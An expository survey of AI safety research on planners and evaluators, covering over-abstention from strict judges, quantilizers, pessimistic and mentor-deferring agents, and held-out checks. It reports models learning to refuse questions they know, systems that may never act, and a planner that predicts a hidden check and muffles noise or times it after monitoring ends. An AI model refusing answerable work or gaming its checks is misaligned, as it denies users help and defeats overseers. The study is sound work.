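A different drawback of caution is better supported. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 814 runs to either answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" earned half a point. Answering therefore had a higher expected score only when the grader was more likely to accept the answer than reject it.

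In many runs, another language model, the judge, graded each answer by estimating the probability that it was correct, without seeing the right answer. With a threshold of 50 percent, one judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained against it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35 percent of answers. For Llama's answers, this took a threshold of about 98 percent, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic after giving it a 96 percent chance of being correct.

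Seventeen of the 750 training questions were about the capitals of former states. Llama already answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98 percent of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, such as Vienna for Austria-Hungary and Belgrade for Yugoslavia. It still named the capitals of Kazakhstan and the United States. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94 percent of the capitals it had said it didn't know, so it had not forgotten them.

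To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and edited only the twelve, first using a more lenient threshold at which the judge accepted as many answers as an answer key would. Llama refused 5 percent of the unseen former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90 percent when it rejected them all. With the strict threshold, refusal rose from 31 percent with none rejected to 85 percent with four and 97 percent with all twelve. Results varied a good deal between runs, but in the strict test every run with all twelve rejected had more refusals than any run with none rejected.

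A trained model can separate two categories more sharply than its judge does. OLMo-2, acting as the judge, rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. The Llama models trained with this judge refused to answer questions about former states 89 percent of the time and questions about present-day states 5 percent of the time, which is close to a rule of refusing only questions about former states.

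Yue and Vance also tried using the majority verdict of a jury of five judges, made as strict as the single judges, but it didn't help. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the twelve because the judges shared the error. After training on the jury's verdicts, Qwen refused to name 85 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95 percent. Yue and Vance calculated that a more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but they didn't train a model with it.

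The loss is also hard to notice if a developer monitors only accuracy and the overall abstention rate. Models trained by strict judges withheld about as many answers they knew (25.5 per 100 questions) as models whose grader rejected correct answers at random (26.6), but the strict judges changed which questions the models refused.

The effect was not limited to former states. On 2,569 new questions, Llama models trained by strict judges refused 83 percent of the questions about which country something is in that they had almost always answered correctly before training. Models trained with equally frequent but random rejections refused 42 percent of such questions, and models trained with an answer key refused 3 percent.

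### Clear cases lost to caution

The experiment doesn't directly test the proposal, because the trained model abstains and the judge only accepts or rejects, whereas in the proposal the evaluator abstains. But it suggests how training could go wrong. If designers use a strict judge to teach an evaluator when to abstain, the evaluator may stop returning "yes" for a whole class of clear cases. If they then train a planner on the evaluator's verdicts and treat every "cannot say" as a "no", the planner may stop proposing cases in that class.

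The lost cases were clear ones, such as Rome being the capital of the Roman Empire, and the model could still produce the right answers. Similarly, a judge that was slightly unsure about eleven vegetarian burritos might teach an evaluator to abstain on vegetarian burritos in general.

A planner that needs only one burrito can still succeed when its evaluator rejects many good ones, unless the user is vegetarian and the evaluator rejects every vegetarian burrito. But rejecting good burritos can also make a bad choice more likely. Suppose an evaluator accepts 1,000 sound burritos and one poisonous one. If a stricter version rejects 900 of the sound ones but still accepts the poisonous one, the poisonous share of accepted burritos rises from about 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. Designers who make an evaluator stricter should therefore check what it still accepts in each category, instead of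 assuming that fewer acceptances mean a safer set.

Wrongly accepted answers spread much less in these experiments. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the trained model usually memorised it for that question only, and about 9 percent of the effect carried over to new questions. How far an error spreads seems to depend on whether it follows a visible pattern, not on whether it is an acceptance or a rejection. When Yue and Vance used a grader that rewarded long wrong answers, the models gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. A planner could likewise learn a general trick from an evaluator that repeatedly made the same kind of false acceptance.

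Models trained with more knowledgeable graders refused questions about at most 2 percent of the former-state capitals they had known. These graders were the answer key, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and a judge that could see the right answers. The results come from small models and short answers. Yue and Vance tried one task in which models had to decide whether to refuse requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it remains unclear whether the effect extends to longer or more open tasks.

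Yue and Vance also found a way to teach abstention without a judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 matched, they rewarded the model for giving that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this worked almost as well as training with the answer key, and the models refused only about one in ten questions about former-state capitals they had known. The method did worse for Qwen on one set of questions, where the model often gave the same wrong answer across samples. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 solved the problem, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to choose that threshold.

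## How much does it help to limit the search?

A planner asked for a burrito is safer if it chooses among ordinary burritos than if it may try any arrangement of atoms. If the candidates come from an ordinary source, designers can calculate how much harm a given amount of search can add. This holds even if the evaluator is useless.

### Bits of unnaturalness

Taylor derived the calculation in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Her system learns a base distribution b, where b(x) is the probability that ordinary burrito-making produces burrito x. A random draw from b should be about as safe as an ordinary burrito. But b gives every arrangement of atoms some probability, however tiny. Suppose the factory can print only some burritos, and the system restricts b to those. If all the printable burritos contain hostile machines, a draw from the restricted distribution is certain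 to contain them, even though such burritos have negligible probability under b.

Let f(x) be the probability that the planner ends up choosing x. The planner's bits of unnaturalness are

k = log₂ (largest value of f(x) / b(x)),

so no outcome is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under the planner as under the base distribution. If c(x) is the harm from x, and harm is never negative, then

Σ f(x) × c(x) ≤ 2ᵏ × Σ b(x) × c(x).

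The planner's expected harm is therefore at most 2ᵏ times that of a random ordinary burrito. Designers can use this bound without knowing which burritos are harmful or why.

Suppose the evaluator accepts a share p of the base distribution, and the planner picks at random among the accepted burritos. Each accepted burrito becomes 1/p times as likely as before, an increase of log₂(1/p) bits. Best-of-N makes a burrito at most N times as likely, an increase of at most log₂ N bits, because a burrito x can win only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability b(x). Picking the best of N accepted burritos therefore makes a burrito at most N/p times as likely.

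With p = 1 percent and N = 100, the factor is 10,000. A disaster that occurs with one ordinary burrito in a million can then occur with at most 1 percent of the planner's choices. Counting draws gives the same figure, because the planner needs about 10,000 draws to collect 100 accepted burritos, and a one-in-a-million disaster has about a 1 percent chance of turning up in 10,000 draws.

| How the planner chooses | Largest factor | Bits | Highest chance of the one-in-a-million disaster |
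|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| Random accepted burrito, p = 1% | 100 | 6.6 | 0.01% |
| Best of 100 accepted burritos | 10,000 | 13.3 | 1% |
| Best of 10,000 accepted burritos | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 100% |

These figures assume that the evaluator accepts every disastrous burrito. If tests on ordinary burritos show that it rejects 99 out of 100 disastrous ones, the 1 percent falls to 0.01 percent. Such tests are informative because the planner's candidates come from the same source as the test cases. For the same reason, a bound on the error rate among accepted burritos still applies when multiplied by N, though it would mean little if the planner invented its own cases. If one accepted burrito in 100,000 is a false acceptance, the best of 100 will be one at most once in 1,000 searches.

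The protection runs out quickly, though. If a planner deliberately makes a burrito that kitchens would produce once in 10³⁰ tries, it uses about 100 bits, and the bound is then useless.

Within the bound, the effect of more search depends on where the evaluator makes mistakes. *Whether or Where?* (2026) ranks a language model's answers by score and examines how their true quality changes with rank. When N is already large, the effect of one more draw depends mainly on the quality of answers near the top 1/N of scores. Suppose quality collapses only in the top 0.1 percent. Best-of-N picks an answer from there about 1 percent of the time with N = 10, 10 percent with N = 100 and 63 percent with N = 1,000. A designer who tested only small values of N would hardly notice the problem.

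### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the quantilizer, an agent that Taylor also designed around this bound. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top share q. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times.

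Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and also has the highest score. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of all million plans will choose it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it once in 10,000 times. The random choice is essential, because a planner that always returns the same plan x has f(x) = 1, so its factor is 1/b(x), or a million here.

A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under a given cap on f(x)/b(x). If the cap is 1/q, the best strategy gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next one, until the probabilities add up to 1. These actions make up exactly the top share q of the base distribution. Best-of-N with N = 1/q obeys the same cap but has a slightly lower expected score. If scores are uniform from 0 to 1, the best of 100 samples averages 0.990, while a quantilizer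 with q = 0.01 averages 0.995.

MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by spreading another fatal illness. People almost never take such actions, so a quantilizer is unlikely to take them either, even if a badly written goal gives them a high score. For the same reason, a quantilizer is unlikely to hand the task to a second system that maximizes without limit, though an agent that only needs a good enough score might well do so.

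A quantilizer needs a base distribution, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers getting one from a language model. A designer could ask the model how a good and capable person would accomplish a task, sample N answers and keep the best. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples, so 10 bits take about 1,000 samples and 20 bits take about a million. The post concludes that a quantilizer gains little over the language model alone, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

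The base distribution may itself be unsafe. The language model might write as someone who wrongly believes he is good, or as a deceptive AI posing as a person. A commenter considered this a more important weakness than the risk added by filtering, and the arithmetic supports that view. If the model proposes something disastrous once in 1,000 answers instead of once in a million, filtering that can multiply the risk by 10,000 leaves no protection.

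### Objections to the bound

The cap treats harmless novelty the same way it treats poison. If one ordinary burrito in a million uses a certain brand of tortilla, a planner that always buys that brand uses up 20 bits. Taylor warned that this could paralyse a system, because every new method of making burritos produces ones that older methods rarely would. In *Conservative classifiers*, she used the same cap to decide when an evaluator should abstain. She noticed that in the extreme case where the data carry dates, every new example differs from all the training examples, so the evaluator rejects almost everything.

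The measure can also favour the wrong option. In Armstrong's story of the radioactive burrito, the measure rates ordinary burritos as infinitely unnatural, and adding the machine-filled burritos makes the system's set of options look more natural.

Many outputs can be unnatural together even if each one is ordinary. Suppose half of all burritos contain beans. A planner that decides whether to add beans uses at most one bit per burrito, but with 1,000 burritos it can encode any 1,000-bit message. The bound still holds for the total harm if each burrito can harm only the person who eats it, because those harms add up. It fails for harms that come from the combination. Taylor suggested limiting how unnatural the process that creates the planner's distribution can be, but did not develop the idea.

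Repeated training raises a similar difficulty because the factors from each round multiply. One commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training to increase its abilities gradually. If each round kept only the top tenth of outputs, a single round could make an output at most 10 times as likely, but ten rounds could make it up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the original model.

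Taylor also worried about remote consequences. Making a burrito might change history for better or worse, and these effects presumably cancel out on average. But a planner that can foresee them needs only one bit of selection to discard the half of all burritos with good effects. If the good and bad halves are worth +1,000 and −1,000, the average falls from zero to −1,000, while the expected harm only doubles, from 500 to 1,000, which the bound permits.

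A bound on harm does not bound regret, which is the value lost compared with a better choice. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a quantilizer can do worse than random ordinary behaviour by any amount. Suppose a tenth of ordinary burritos contain a spice that prevents a disease, and the planner leaves it out to save money. The planner harms nobody in Taylor's sense, but the benefit is lost. This is often tolerable for a planner with a small task, provided that the designers don't rely on anything vital that happens only some of the time in the base distribution.

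### Pessimism that does not depend on a small sample

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound regret for language models, which is how much worse the chosen answer is than the answers of a better strategy. They assume that a reward model's scores have a mean squared error of ε² on the language model's ordinary answers. A number C measures how far the better strategy departs from those ordinary answers. If that strategy picks at random from the best 1 percent of them, C is 100.

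For scores between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + √(N × ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, while the second, which comes from overrated answers, increases. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for N = 100 and 1, the entire range of scores, for N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at this rate. With C = 100 and the best choice of N, best-of-N guarantees a loss of at most about 0.22, while no method can guarantee a loss below about √(C × ε²), or 0.1.

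Their own method, inference-time pessimism, reaches that limit up to a constant factor:

1. Draw N answers from the language model and score them.
2. Find a cut-off λ such that the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average 1 over these answers.
3. Draw fresh answers one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first that passes.

The number β sets the degree of caution. The table shows the result when the language model gives answers with four different scores equally often.

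| Score | Chance with β = 0.1 | Chance with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 50% |

In the ideal version of the method, an answer's weight is the ratio f(x)/b(x) in Taylor's measure. For scores from 0 to 1, this weight can't exceed 1 + 1/β, so with β = 0.1 it is at most 11, or 3.5 bits, however large N becomes. Increasing N makes the method follow its target distribution more closely without adding pressure on the evaluator. In best-of-N, by contrast, increasing N raises both the number of good answers the search finds and the pressure on the evaluator.

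Given enough samples, the regret is at most about

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β.

A large β adds to the middle term because the method makes too little use of good answers, while a small one lets it choose overrated answers, which adds to the last term. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, but designers may not know ε or C. On GSM8K, accuracy with best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy with the pessimistic method rose and then held steady.

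RLHF commonly penalizes departures from the original model differently, based on the logarithm of f(x)/b(x). This penalty permits much larger ratios, up to e^(1/β), or about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues note that it can fail to achieve the optimal guarantee whatever value of β a designer picks.

Yu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on inference-time pessimism, later criticized the method as too conservative in practice. It holds back all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to have misjudged them, and so blocks some that are better. It does give an honest answer and a fraudulent one the same chance if they have the same score and frequency. But Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't depend on telling them apart, whereas Yu and colleagues' penalty on individual answers works only if its measure of uncertainty identifies the ones the reward model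 has misjudged.

### Halting in unknown territory

In a plan with many steps, one step into an unknown situation can make every later prediction worthless. MOReL addresses this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from recorded data without trying anything out. It trains several models on the data and treats a situation as unknown if their predictions differ too much. In the model used for planning, any step into an unknown situation leads to a halt state, which has a very low reward and no exit.

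As with the molecular burrito, a 3-point penalty for using an unfamiliar machine is too small if its burrito is predicted to be worth 4 extra points. If the unfamiliar step leads to a halt state instead, the plan never reaches the burrito, so the burrito's predicted value can't make up for that step. No plan can look much better than it is if the model is accurate wherever it counts as known and halting is worse than anything that could really happen.

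The halt state exists only in the model. It trains the system to avoid unknown states but does not stop a real robot that enters one by accident. It also does not protect against errors that all the models share.

Assuming the worst can also lock a planner into mediocre choices. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two levers. The agent has records of one lever, which pays out half the time, but none of the other. If the penalty on uncertainty is large enough, the agent always pulls the known lever. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent to do well on average over many models that fit the records. This agent tries the unknown lever for a while, then stays with the better one.

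If five trials are enough to judge the lever, then over 100 pulls the agent loses about 2.5 expected payouts when the unknown lever never pays, and gains 50 when it always does. This favours trying it, but only because a bad trial loses so little. A planner that averages its models' predictions can still avoid deadly mistakes. If one model in ten predicts a poisoning that counts as −1,000, the average falls by 100 points and the planner keeps away. If only one model in 1,000 predicts it, the average falls by one point, whereas a planner that uses the worst prediction would still refuse.

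Across 33 sets of recorded data for standard control tasks, Ni and colleagues' method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results so far on seven. It tended to do best where the recorded behaviour was poor. It often plans for 64 to 512 steps, but cuts a simulated plan short when its models' predictions differ too much. The method therefore still limits the search, even though it drops the penalty on uncertainty.

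*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that whether optimism or pessimism works better depends on the task. Optimistic agents did better when the dynamics and rewards had changed since the training data was recorded, and pessimistic agents did better otherwise. The paper's method therefore trains agents with different degrees of caution and learns which to use while acting. This learning takes trial and error, which is acceptable with simulated robots but could be fatal where mistakes affect people.

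### Checking a plan against held-out criteria

Jeremy Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes letting the planner search hard and then testing the result. Gillen compares an extreme plan to an overfitted model, which fits the quirks of its training data and fails on new data. Engineers detect overfitting by holding back some data and testing the model on it. Gillen wants designers to do the same with goals, by describing what they want in many overlapping ways, showing the planner only some of the descriptions, and testing its plan against the rest.

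One of his examples is a system that has to copy a strawberry down to the level of its cells. The planner's goal might cover how the copy looks from several angles, its chemical make-up and how much effort the plan may use. The designers withhold other criteria from the planner: the number and types of cells, a ban on self-copying machines, and a requirement that quantities outside the room, such as the world's population, stay unaffected. If the plan meets these criteria anyway, that is some evidence that the planner's goal captured what the designers meant.

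The evidence weakens each time the designers revise the goal and try again. If each bad plan has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one of 14 bad plans passes about half the time. Gillen warns that revising the goal until a plan passes amounts to training on the held-out criteria.

The choice of criteria also matters. In an example about making coffee, Gillen's held-out list includes both "no loud noises" and the use of the kettle in the kitchen. The user wants quiet, but the kettle is only how the designers expect the coffee to be made. One commenter objected that criteria like the kettle rule out clever solutions along with harmful ones, since being clever partly means doing what nobody expected. Gillen largely agreed. If the criteria are things people care about for their own sake, a strange plan can still pass, so the check avoids the paralysis that Taylor feared.

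### When the planner can predict the check

The main flaw, as Gillen himself notes, is that a planner that can predict the check will plan around it. If a coffee-making planner predicts that someone will listen for loud noises, it can muffle a noisy machine or schedule the noise for just after the monitoring ends. The held-out criteria have then become part of the goal, so passing them is no longer independent evidence.

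Gillen proposes giving the system a conditional goal, "pursue g if g is correctly specified, otherwise shut down", where g is the visible goal. To find out which applies, the system runs a planner that aims only at g and believes its plan will be carried out immediately, then checks that plan against the held-out criteria. The system should have a reason to keep this test accurate, because the right next step depends on the result, just as a patient has a reason not to tamper with a medical test. As a precaution, he gives shutdown the higher value, so that a system that does rig the test will rig it towards shutting down.

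A commenter doubted the comparison with the patient, because a system that prefers some plan to shutting down has a reason to help that plan pass. Gillen replied that the goal's conditional form makes the true answer useful to the system. This works only if the system treats "g is correctly specified" as a settled fact it can't influence, like something in the past. Gillen conceded that building this belief into an advanced AI could be very difficult.

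He also points out that the whole proposal depends on designers being able to run the inner planner without it finding out about the check. He thinks this is feasible because people and game-playing programs routinely simulate opponents who know less than they do. But hiding one check may not be enough, because a planner that has learned how designers usually work could expect hidden criteria in every task and guess what they are.

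A cap on bits of unnaturalness still limits the search when the optimizer has complete information about the evaluator. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, for example, chooses no plan more than 100 times as often as the base distribution does. But this protection depends on the base distribution. If that distribution comes from a language model that already writes plans accounting for hidden checks, those plans are among the ordinary ones, and the cap does not make them rarer.

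## What should the planner do when nothing is clearly acceptable?

A ban on doubtful outcomes leaves the planner with no options if the evaluator accepts none of its candidates. Limiting the search doesn't prevent this, because even burritos from an ordinary kitchen may all be doubtful if the refrigerator has broken. The designers have to decide in advance whether the planner should then do nothing, ask a person, or extend the concept to the new situation.

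### Doing nothing

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has proposed hard-coding inaction as an option that always counts as acceptable. His system would rate how closely each action resembles descriptions such as "I'm causing destruction", and could take an action only if all of its ratings were below 1 percent. If no action passed, the system would do nothing. People would therefore have to keep it out of jobs where inaction is dangerous, such as running an electricity grid or driving a car.

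One failure Byrnes expects is a system that never does anything. Suppose a harmless action has a 2 percent chance of failing any one test. With 100 independent tests, it passes them all only about 13 percent of the time. His remedy is to make the system seek evidence that a rejected action is acceptable, mostly by asking its supervisor. To keep the system from slanting its questions, he would let it decide only when to ask, and the supervisor would then examine a dump of its internal data.

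Inaction isn't always neutral. Armstrong described to Byrnes a system whose behaviour will determine which of two AI designs people deploy, when both would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Even if the system does nothing, one of the two will be deployed. A burrito planner faces a smaller version of this problem if it stops halfway and leaves the gas on. Its designers could let it begin a step only if it can stop safely afterwards, but a surgical robot can't always meet that condition once it has opened a patient.

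In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes worries that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most kinds of work, might come to dislike every option and sit idle until others outcompeted it. He also rules out schemes that prevent unfamiliar behaviour altogether, because he sees no way for a system restricted like that to compete with rogue systems that aren't. This objection is not serious for a planner that makes burritos, but it is for one that has to defend society against other AI systems.

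How much a planner loses by not acting depends on how unfamiliar its situations are. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either act or abstain in each round. If it abstains, it earns 0 and learns nothing. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting changes only gradually with distance from the most familiar situation, where acting is known to earn a positive reward. Suppose acting earns 1 in that situation and the reward can fall by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. At distance 5, acting still earns at least 0.5. At distance 1,000, it could earn anything from 1 down to −99, and the agent can find out only by acting.

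Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is that remote, with a distance that grows with the number of rounds, no method can guarantee that the average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. An agent that always abstains may miss a reward every time, but a single attempt may lose more than all those rewards combined. For less extreme cases, they give a method that acts only within a trusted region and stops acting in any part of it that proves harmful. The region can be wider in a longer run because each mistake then has less effect on the average. With this method, the average loss does shrink to zero if situations arrive at random from a fixed source. A planner that picks its own situations doesn't meet that condition. The assumption that abstaining always earns 0 also fails in jobs where abstaining does harm.

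### Getting language models to stop

A developer can get some useful caution from a language model by telling it when to stop. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports a test in which 12 models each carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. One set of instructions told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On scales from 0 to 3, these instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.03. Plaut points out that the test doesn't show whether quitting caused the gain or whether any reminder about safety would have worked as well.

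Training can have a larger effect. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that a small model's error rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from about 79 to about 9 percent when the model learned to use a fallback. Its success rate fell by only about 3 points, so it must have declined most of the problems, and it would have got nearly all of those wrong. Models trained with a standard method sometimes ended up abstaining on everything, as Che and colleagues had also found, while those trained with the new method kept improving.

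### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Asking a person lets the planner continue when it can't judge its options alone, but the designers need a rule for when it should ask. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe.

The agent has a set of world models that each predict what will happen and how much reward will follow. It updates the models' probabilities as it observes the world. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then scores each plan by the lowest value that any selected model predicts, and prefers the plan with the highest score.

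Suppose the agent has four models and two plans, with values from 0 to 1.

| Model | Probability | Kitchen burrito | Molecular burrito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods work | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The machine is slow | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The machine makes poison | 12% | 0.5 | 0 |
| The kitchen is contaminated | 3% | 0 | 0.9 |

A planner that used the average would build the machine, which has an expected value of about 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the kitchen. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only the top two models and also builds the machine. With β = 0.95, it considers three, so the machine's worst case is 0 and it cooks instead. With β = 0.98, it considers all four, both plans have a worst case of 0, and the agent defers to its mentor.

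The agent can also defer when it has an acceptable plan. At each step it draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy, at random according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from whatever situation the agent has reached, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice as much, the agent comes to favour heads.

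Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a model that matches μ exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can count against μ_E without counting equally against μ. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps μ_E among the models it considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. It must choose another plan or defer. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

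1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the probability it gave μ_E at the start. If that was one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999.

The designers don't have to describe E or even know that it would be bad. Yudkowsky claimed the same advantage for narrow boundaries, which exclude ricin even though nobody has listed it. The theorem applies only if a computer could recognise E within the time and memory limits that define the agent's set of models. It also doesn't rule out the mentor causing E. The argument works equally well for harmless events that have never happened before, so a very pessimistic agent treats many of them as potentially fatal until its mentor has shown otherwise.

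Nobody can build this agent for a complex world. Its set of models must include the true one, and any set broad enough to safely assume this, such as all computable models, is infinite. The agent would have to update every model's probability after each observation, then compare every possible plan under the worst of these models. Cohen and Hutter say this is tractable only when the set is very simple. Their performance results also describe long-run behavior and don't specify how many questions the mentor must answer first.

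### Chances that multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the world models with a measure of how similar two situations are. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of all the payoffs. If the payoff is 0.999 in every round, the average is also 0.999, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only 37 percent. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

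The agent never sees its payoffs, because surviving a round doesn't reveal how risky the round was. Instead, it assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as good in a similar one, an assumption called local generalization. Copying the mentor's action to a situation at distance D lowers the payoff by at most L × D, for some fixed number L.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, each with its own right action, and the agent can't learn about one section by asking about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action reduces the payoff by only 1/40,000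 on average, but after roughly 450,000 of them the agent's chance of having survived is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

Plaut and his co-authors show that both regret and the rate of questions can go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a known set that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The unknown age limit for burritos doesn't meet this condition, because some range of ages always remains in doubt. The alternative is a finite VC dimension together with an opponent who can choose only a spread-out distribution of situations, and so can't aim precisely at that range.

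The method keeps a weight for each policy in the set and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It usually follows a policy drawn at random according to these weights, which make mistakes rare. It occasionally asks the mentor at random times to keep the weights accurate. It also asks whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

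How much this helps depends on the number of properties, n, that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret over T rounds is at most T^(−1/(2n + 1)), and the number of questions is at most T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). For a million rounds and a single property, these limits are 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for questions. With ten properties, they rise to 0.52 and about 720,000, so the planner might save the mentor little work.

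### Earning a reward without second chances

An agent could avoid catastrophe without achieving anything, so Plaut and his co-authors ended their earlier paper by asking whether an agent could also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The agent starts with no knowledge and nobody ever resets it. Its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

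The Heaven or Hell problem shows why the planner needs help. An agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no evidence about which is which, and it can't undo its first choice. A mentor who knows which action is better removes the difficulty.

The comparison with the mentor is also stricter than Cohen and Hutter's. An agent that is already in Hell does as well as any mentor could from there, so it would pass a test that starts from its present situation. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place, and each then faces the consequences of its own choices. The result still assumes local generalization and a learnable set of policies, and its regret bound worsens quickly as the number of properties grows. According to Plaut's research agenda, the method also needs perfect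 measurements of the distance between situations, which is unrealistic.

The quality of this distance check matters a great deal. Plaut's agenda describes a test with CoinRun, a video game where an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than calling the mentor at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were simple. One called the mentor when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and the other called with a fixed probability at every step. The second helps because an agent that hasn't finished after a long time is probably stuck, but it doesn't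 help if pursuing the wrong goal does harm straight away.

### Extending the concept

If it is unclear whether a new case counts as a burrito, the planner could instead work out how the concept should apply. Armstrong calls this "concept extrapolation" and uses "model splintering" for the breakdown that makes it necessary. A car in a new colour is a trivial case, since everyone would still call it a car. Armstrong told AXRP that other concepts have several successors. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot something feels. No theory shows that extrapolation must work or that it must fail.

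He illustrates the method with images of one handwritten digit above another. In the training data, either both digits are zeros and the label is "zero", or both are ones and the label is "one". The label could refer to the top digit, the bottom digit or any curve in either. If the system then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, and it forms a candidate concept for each. Images that mixed the left and right halves of digits would suggest different candidates. The system can therefore learn from unlabelled data which readings it needs to distinguish, but not which one people intended.

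*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of an algorithm called ACE on the same game. An agent trained with the coin on the right explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards. ACE compared what the agent saw with the rewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate goals: get the coin, or reach the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. Another pursued the correct goal, which a person picked after looking at one picture for each candidate. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

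| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent barely beat the one that only moved right, so it probably collected most of its coins by accident. The last agent would turn back for a coin it had passed. These results are good evidence that one well-chosen question can help in many later situations, whereas handing over control helps only in the current level. But the last agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and it had practised in the new levels with its chosen goal. Armstrong's company owns the algorithm and hasn't published it. A person could also tell the two candidate goals apart at a glance, which won't be possible in most disputes about "safe" or "voluntary".

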